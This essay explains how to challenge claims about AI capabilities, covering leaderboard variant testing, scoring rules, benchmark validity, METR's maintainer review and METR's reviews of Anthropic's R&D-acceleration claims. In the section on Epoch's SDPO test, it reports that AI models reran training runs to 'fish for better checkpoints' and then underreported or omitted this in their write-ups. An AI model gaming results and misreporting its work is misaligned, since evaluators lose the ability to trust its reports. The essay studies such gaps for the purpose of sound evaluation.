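Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked each unnamed model who had made it. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Companies could test such variants without publishing the scores, then release whichever did best. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

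To see how much luck could affect scores, researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in a leaderboard. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would raise the best score by only about 11 points, and that the effect would fade as new votes came in.

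The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how much luck alone can raise a score. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points, from a formula that overstates the rise somewhat, and the operators give 11. A rise of any of these sizes could change a model's rank when four models are within 17 points of each other.

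The paper gets its larger figures, such as a rise of about 50 points from 20 variants, by assuming that the variants really differ in quality. The operators objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. A more basic problem with treating such a rise as bias is that most of it can reflect real differences between the variants. If the variants' true scores typically differ from their average by 20 points, the best-scoring of 50 would come out about 47 points above that average. About 43 of those points would reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, and about four would be luck.

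The operators are therefore right that most of a large rise must come from a better model, at least by the voters' standards. But the practice still favours companies that can enter many variants, because a company whose models are weaker on average can overtake one that enters a single model. It also rewards whatever Arena's voters like, which may not be what a buyer needs.

Even a real advantage helps users only if the company releases the variant that earned the score. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to voters, and the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

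LMArena has since changed its rules, though less than the critics wanted. Under the May rules in its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a score was "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release. In September, LMArena extended a similar label, "preliminary", to every model tested anonymously and later released, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). Singh and colleagues had also asked LMArena to limit private variants and publish all their scores. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let companies test several variants and receive the results privately.

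New votes remove the bias only if the final score excludes the old ones. If the score combines 3,000 lucky votes with 3,000 new ones, about half the original error remains.

### One attempt, the best of ten, or a vote

Developers also gain points by changing how they turn several attempts into a score. Imagine a test of 100 questions. A model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, a 30 per cent chance on each of another 30, and no chance on the last 20. If it makes ten attempts at every question, the developer can report any of these scores:

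| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of single attempts (pass@1) | 54 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 53 to 76 |
| At least one of ten attempts is right (pass@10) | 79 |
| All ten attempts are right (pass^10) | 17 |

The result of the vote depends on whether the model's wrong answers to the 30 harder questions vary or repeat.

A chart that compares one model's single-attempt score with another's best-of-ten score can show a 25-point gap between identical models. OpenAI's comparison of other products with o3 at "aggressive" settings carried a similar risk. A footnote that names the settings makes such a chart accurate, but the reader still can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model. The chart needs at least one scoring rule that applies to every model.

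Each rule suits a different claim. Best-of-ten is reasonable where something can reliably pick out the right answer, such as a program that checks proofs. It also suits a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, since an attacker can try many times. A majority vote suits a product that runs the model ten times and takes the most common answer, and the cost of running it should appear next to its score. Someone who delegates a task once and doesn't check the result needs the single-attempt score, and also the all-ten score if a single failure would be serious.

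As Wang points out, averaging several attempts reduces the noise in a score without changing what it measures, while voting changes the expected score. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, also changes the expected score. In one of Miller's examples, making a model always give its most likely answer raises its expected score from 67 to 75 per cent, although the model hasn't changed.

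The margin of error is also harder to estimate for best-of-*k* scores. Qiu's correction for related items worked well for single attempts, but for the best of 16 attempts on ten templates, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 76 per cent of the time. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* reports that, on several mathematics contests, averages with intervals ranked models more stably than pass@k did, and with far fewer attempts.

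## Judging the step from a test score to a real ability

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Even if the index is accurate, anyone who concluded from it that the models could do an Epoch employee's job would have been wrong.

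A challenger can dispute a conclusion like this without disputing any of the numbers.

### From test items to real use

Suppose again that a model repairs 62 of 100 faulty programs, and its developer concludes that the model can do the work of a software engineer. The developer has made three inferences, and a challenger can attack each one.

| Inference | What it assumes | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|
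| From items to score | The tasks and grader are sound, the model had not seen the answers, and chance does not explain the result | Show a broken test, a leaked answer or a wide margin of error |
| From score to ability | The tasks cover the whole ability, and nothing else drives the score | Name a part of the ability that the tasks leave out, or another explanation for the score |
| From ability to real use | Real work resembles the test in its tasks, standards and conditions | Measure the model on real work, or identify a difference that matters |

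Inferring an ability from a test score depends on construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Evaluators can check this by comparing how different tests rank the same models. A test of software repair should rank models similarly to other tests of software repair, and less similarly to a test of medical knowledge. If it agrees equally well with both, it may be measuring something more general, such as the ability to follow long instructions. This is only a hint, because a model that is better at one thing is often better at most things.

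Researchers criticised overly broad conclusions from benchmarks well before the current models. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) objected to treating ImageNet as a measure of "visual understanding", or GLUE, a set of language tasks, as a measure of "language understanding". They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is said to contain everything in the whole wide world, but after rooms for carrots and for things you find on a wall, the visitor reaches a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside.

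Raji and her co-authors still think benchmarks are useful. So does the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in an interview with Quanta Magazine. A benchmark can help researchers tell which of two methods works better, even if it reveals little about what either could do outside the test.

Every test differs from real use in some way, so a challenger has to explain why a particular difference matters. The objection "This isn't real engineering" is too vague to test. "Each task names the faulty file, but customers' bug reports don't" is better because anyone with access to the model can delete the file names and run the test again.

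### How well benchmark makers support their claims

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how 445 benchmarks for language models justify the conclusions people draw from them. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. Then 29 experts selected the 445 that met the criteria, such as introducing a new benchmark or substantially changing an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

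| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Gave no definition of what they measured | 21.8% |
| Gave a definition, but a contested one | About 37% |
| Took at least some items from whatever was readily available | 39.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

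Almost three in five therefore lacked an agreed definition of what they were measuring. If two people mean different things by "reasoning", they can accept the same score and still disagree about whether the model reasons.

Convenience sampling, or using items because they are readily available, can make a test unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

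The paper makes eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. Two of these are especially useful for challenging a claim. If a test requires answers in a strict format, an evaluator can test the formatting separately to see whether it explains the failures. The evaluator can also sort a model's errors by cause. If most failures on a reasoning test come from misread tables, the score is a poor measure of reasoning.

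Bean and colleagues apply their own advice to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are more cautious about using the same questions and scores to measure logical reasoning in general, which would need a clearer argument.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may include many of those in product announcements. The experts also had to use judgement, and on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement was moderate. The average kappa was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, so the omission supports only an undercutting challenge.

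### What kind of ability a score reflects

Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should state their theory of capability, because the same results can support different conclusions under different theories. The usual method counts every question equally. Item response theory, which many adaptive exams use, gives more weight to questions that better separate strong test-takers from weak ones. It can do this by adding a weight, *a*, for each question to the formula that Keller and colleagues used:

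log(P/(1 − P)) = a × ability − difficulty

The larger a question's *a* is, the more strongly success on it depends on ability. Two models that answer the same number of questions correctly can receive different ability estimates if one did better on the questions with a high *a*.

Other theories treat ability as a set of separate skills. A test-taker who has all the skills for a question may still slip, and one who lacks a skill may guess correctly. Imagine that 60 of the 100 repair tasks name the faulty file, so the model only has to write the fix, while in the other 40 it also has to find the fault. Suppose the model can write fixes but cannot find faults. If it slips on 10 per cent of the tasks it has the skills for and gets lucky on 5 per cent of the others, its expected score is

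0.9 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 56

The usual method predicts that the model can repair 56 per cent of faulty programs. The skills theory predicts a success rate of about 5 per cent in a job where nobody tells the model which file to fix. An evaluator can test which prediction is better by scoring the tasks that identify the file separately from those that don't.

Theories made for people may also need changes before they fit AI. A person's slow answer is often a sign of effort, but a slow model may just be running on a busy server. The number of tokens used may be more informative for models that can decide how long to reason. Jo and Wilson offer an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record and justify their assumptions, so that others can challenge them. They don't claim that one theory is best.

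In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) makes the stricter demand that a benchmark distinguish systems that have the mechanism behind an ability from systems that get the same results another way. Otherwise, Kalaitzidis argues, developers optimise for the benchmark and researchers gradually redefine the ability as whatever the benchmark measures.

The paper applies this to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns by itself from its surroundings. They suggest comparing how many trials a system and a person need to learn a new task, and counting how many hours of language the system needs to reach a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match people on both measures without learning from feedback in real time. A better test would interrupt the feedback and check whether the system's learning changed.

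For many purposes, though, a score only needs to predict results. A company that wants its software repaired needs to know how often the repairs will work, and has little reason to care how the model produces them. Kalaitzidis allows for this objection. The method presupposes claims about mechanisms rather than behaviour, and the paper says the method should be rejected if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions just as well.

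The stricter demand is therefore reasonable for a claim that a model "understands" or learns as a child does, but too strict for a claim that it repairs software. It may also be impossible to meet in full, since two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on any finite test. But mechanisms matter even to a buyer when the real work differs from the test. If a model can fix faults but not find them, for example, a buyer who knows how it earned its score can predict where it will fail.

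### From a flawed benchmark to an impossible ability

Critics can also conclude too much from benchmarks. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence, AI with the general intelligence of a human, is mathematically impossible. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that nobody can model adequately from past data, so good results on past data do not guarantee good results in the future. To answer people who point to rising scores, they cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified and similar findings about other benchmarks.

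The audits weaken the evidence from scores, but showing that a test measures general ability poorly gives no reason to think that machines can never have it. The claim of impossibility therefore has to rest on the theoretical argument alone. That argument also has a gap, because a skill may often carry over to new situations in practice even if nothing guarantees that it will. Landgrebe and Smith also cite the low early scores on SWE-bench Pro, while acknowledging that its tasks are harder, but the best score has since passed 80 per cent.

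### Measuring performance on real work

Researchers have used several methods to measure whether a skill carries over from a test to real work, and each method is suited to challenging different claims.

| Design | Claim it can challenge | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Project maintainers review code that passed its tests | Code that passes is ready to use | The model could write acceptable code with feedback |
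| Researchers compare coding activity with software releases | More code means equally more finished software | The model writes good code |
| An organisation grades models on its own tasks | The model meets this employer's standard | The model is useful to the staff as an assistant |
| Researchers grade an agent's attempt at their own unpublished question | The agent reliably produces publishable research | The agent sometimes produces it |
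| Agents try to match a recent human invention | The model can match any such invention on this budget | The model can invent something else |

In a March 2026 METR study, four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and were not told who or what had written each patch. They accepted 68 per cent of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them.

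METR scored the models relative to the human fixes. If the maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34 per cent of tasks, the model scores 50, because that is half the 68 per cent acceptance rate for human fixes. On average, the models scored about 24 points lower on this measure than on the automated tests. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

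Some of the rejected patches had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which means the tests were too lenient. So the gap exists partly because the benchmark has faults and partly because real projects have higher standards than the benchmark's tests.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The sample has only 47 human fixes, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 per cent, and the correct score for the model that scored 50 could be anywhere from 43 to 63. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found one exception, but Aggarwal and Hu later found many more tests that seemed too strict, so the real gap may be smaller.

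METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems.

Even acceptable code may not lead to much more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. If both figures applied to the same developers, their activity would be 2.8 times as high and their releases 1.3 times as high, so they would make less than half as many releases per unit of activity. The extra code might be poor, but it might also be waiting for someone to review it or decide what to do with it. The result is a good reason to doubt that a company whose programmers write three times as much code will ship three times as much software,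 but it is much weaker evidence about how well a model can program.

An employer can also test models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, did this with tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standards they expect of people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. This score measures how much of a grading rubric the work satisfied, not the share of Epoch's jobs that the models could do. A chart that meets two thirds of the requirements might be nearly finished, or it might be useless because the data are wrong.

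### Testing whether AI can do research

Research is harder to grade than software, partly because experts disagree about what is good. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. If each weak paper had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one acceptance.

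Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then asked authors of those papers to grade the results as conference reviewers would. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, computing power for experiments and web access.

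The agents did all the engineering for hundreds of experiments, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. One of the human graders, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had concluded that no signal of a certain kind could work after trying a few without success.

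The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, and both papers were over the conference's page limit. The harness doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Nearly all the same problems appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness.

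Two failures in two attempts rule out only success rates above about 78 per cent. The logs are better evidence than the count because they show similar errors of judgement in both runs. They support the claim that these agents had a serious weakness in mid-2026, but not that AI agents cannot do open-ended research.

Epoch AI set a narrower task with a measurable result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way to train a model after its main training. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper on SDPO.

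On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. With similar training times, it achieved 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own write-ups made the results look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. While working, Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. A developer who announces the best of 50 variants misleads readers in the same way, but here the model being tested made the selection. An evaluator should therefore rerun an agent's winning method from scratch before believing the agent's report.

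The test covered only one invention, so it can't show how often the models would succeed at others. But it suggests that coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, also failed to match the original result. Fable 5 also failed to match it when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

### Human baselines

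A score is easier to interpret next to human scores on the same test, but only 32.4 per cent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included this comparison. When a developer says that a model is "better than humans", a challenger should ask who the humans were, how many there were, how much time and motivation they had, and what tools they could use.

Suppose that specialists score 90 per cent on a test with an hour and a computer, and students score 40 per cent in ten minutes without a computer. A model that scores 60 per cent beats the students but not the specialists. The comparison also depends on how many people took the test. If five specialists average 80 per cent, and their scores typically differ from that average by 10 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average specialist score runs from about 68 to 92, so a model that scores 85 has not clearly beaten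 specialists in general.

METR's study shows how much a baseline can change what a result means. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their projects had accepted. Without that baseline, a reader might blame the model for every model patch they rejected. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair to the models, because people had usually revised the human fixes in response to feedback.

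The comparison group also affects METR's time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. If a repair takes a newcomer to a project four hours and the project's maintainer one hour, a model's success on it counts as completing a four-hour task or a one-hour task, depending on whose time is used.

The research tests compared models with unusually successful people. Researchers published SDPO because it worked, and nobody knows how many others tried to invent something similar and failed. A typical researcher with 3,000 hours of computing might not have matched it either. Epoch's result is strong evidence that the models don't equal the best recent human work, but weaker evidence that they don't equal an average researcher.

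The researchers whose questions Kirgis and colleagues used had worked on them for months, while the agents had six days. A fairer baseline would give other researchers the same question, time and budget. But both agents spent less than half of their budget for running the model and chose their main directions early, so a lack of time or money is unlikely to be the only reason they failed.

The right group to compare a model with depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether to replace a team needs to compare the model with that team, including the team's knowledge of the organisation. A person with no access to a specialist may only need to know whether the model does better than she would alone.

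### How quickly the results go out of date

METR's study of maintainers appeared in March 2026, but its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The study's finding that code can pass tests and still be unacceptable to maintainers remains useful because it concerns what the tests leave out. The 24-point gap was measured on five older models, so it is not an estimate of the gap for December's models.

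Epoch's workplace tests show how quickly evidence of AI failure can become outdated. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. By October, the leading models satisfied about two thirds of Epoch's rubric. These results don't measure the rate of progress, because Epoch had changed the set of tasks in between, but a critic who still cited the February result in October would have misled people.

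In November, OpenAI reported that its agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of a trained model. These results make it risky to assume that newer agents would fail in the same way as those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. They don't rebut that study's findings, because its agents worked for days on questions with no fixed answer.

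Some tests also stop working as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Epoch's test can't determine whether a model would have invented the SDPO method itself if the model has already seen the SDPO paper. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used is now public too. Evaluators will need new, unpublished questions to find out whether newer models have overcome these failures, and should run at least one older model on them to check that the new questions are not easier.

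## Challenging claims that rest on unpublished evidence

Outsiders can't test how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic, because the company holds the scores of unreleased models, the data on training compute and the records of how staff use AI. Someone who doubts its account can work from the figures it publishes or rely on an evaluator who has seen the rest. METR has been that evaluator for Anthropic's claims about AI-driven research.

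Anthropic makes these claims in its risk reports, where it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One worry is that AI could automate research, including AI research, and so produce dangerous technology before anyone can prepare for it.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

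METR began its review on 6 March 2026. Anthropic gave it a confidential supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from the company's own monitoring for faster progress. METR also had Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, rated each main claim on three scales: whether the reasoning supported it, whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, and whether the reviewers agreed with it. The reviewers could therefore accept a claim and still reject the argument for it. They also graded each objection by how much it mattered to the conclusion.

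| Objection | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer to the main question was "less than 50 per cent" | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work, as people did in METR's earlier trials with programmers | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic did not argue for its assumption that AI research gives early warning of automation in other dangerous fields | Significant |
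| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and headings may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

The main question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent. This was a bigger problem than the small sample, because a thousand employees ticking that box would have left the same uncertainty.

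Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Checking only the high answers can only lower the result, because nobody corrects those who misread the question in the other direction. An auditor makes the same kind of mistake by looking for broken test items only among a model's failures.

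One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not answer.

METR's challenge was purely undercutting. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely for reasons from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

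METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes. The second version drops the objection about the miscounted answer and one minor objection. METR's main finding, that the evidence was inadequate, is the same in both. Neither version covers Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic had described in April, so by May the agreed conclusion applied only to older models.

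### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the speed-up from a figure Anthropic had published. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown as much. But Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher produced, if each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Outsiders cannot check the assumption about quality without seeing the code, and other research has found that AI raises coding activity far more than it raises software releases.

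Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. By then Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

A factor of two matters because it is an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the threshold's definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

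METR read the private version of the report, along with a large amount of other internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

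The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. If a company's central estimate is 1.97, and such estimates are typically off by 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is about 46 per cent. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but "not yet" sounds more confident than the private version.

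In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration, and that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR was again challenging the support for Anthropic's claim, and did not claim to have shown that the models had crossed the threshold. Readers of the public report could not have made this challenge because they lacked the private estimate.

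### METR's own estimate

On the same day, METR published a separate estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a time commitment equal to about two and a half full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It saw scores for unreleased models but, as Brinsa notes, did not ask to try the models and was not given access to them.

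Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose in two periods:

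acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year before then)

The result was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

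Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models made a lasting change in that rate more plausible. Since some of these models had no release date, METR placed them on the timeline by when most employees could use them.

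METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for the training run.

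Whether this amounts to a doubling depends on the comparison. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. The threshold, as the LessWrong post quotes it, compares current progress with past rates. In Benzinga's account of the August report, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. The same figures can therefore show a doubling under the first comparison but not the second. METR's baseline period also included some help from AI, so doubling that period's rate of progress is harder than doubling the rate of a period without AI.

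METR's estimate does not rebut the August claim, because it describes October and draws on later models. It does support one of METR's objections from May. Progress had sped up a great deal even though AI was still mostly helping people do research, and ruling out full automation would not have ruled out such a speedup. It is less clear how far the gains carry over to open-ended research, and two of the models that Epoch AI tested could not match a recent human invention in AI training.

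### What Anthropic removed, and how it replied

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because this confidential information could help other AI developers go faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

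The index is some of the evidence that remains public, but on its own it is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold one. To accept "about twice", a reader has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR's finding that nothing it observed would stop progress from accelerating further is even harder to check. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so an outsider cannot tell which ones METR considered.

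There is some reason to trust METR here. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. The team also disclosed that its members did not all agree.

Anthropic did not dispute the main findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weaker one to keep them from a second evaluator who has the same duty of confidentiality and could check METR's reading of them.

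Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and from Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it, so the filing settled whether the policy applied. It left unresolved whether the July models, or any since, had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, which the company did not concede.

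### What makes a confidential review credible

An evaluator who receives only the public version of a report cannot tell whether the missing passages matter. METR received both a redacted and an unredacted draft when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had removed text that could help people misuse AI, and commercially sensitive text that it thought had too little public benefit to justify publishing. It asked METR and an internal team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, also drew on an unredacted copy.

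Readers then need to know whether redactions affected the evaluator's findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore rely on its published reasoning much more than on that of the November assessment, which states that important material was redacted. Such a statement is useful only if the developer cannot remove it, and METR had secured the right to make one.

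An absence of redactions is not always a sign of openness, as three of METR's 2026 reviews illustrate.

| Review | What METR used | What Anthropic could do | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May | A confidential supplement and answers to questions | Redact the review or veto it | Nothing |
| Misalignment, October | The internal version of the August report | Redact the review or veto it | Nothing |
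| Speed of progress, November | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the October review relatively lightweight. It contained little that Anthropic would have needed to hide. In November METR had seen far more, so Anthropic had more to remove. A heavily redacted review based on deep access may still be more useful to readers than a complete review based on very little access.

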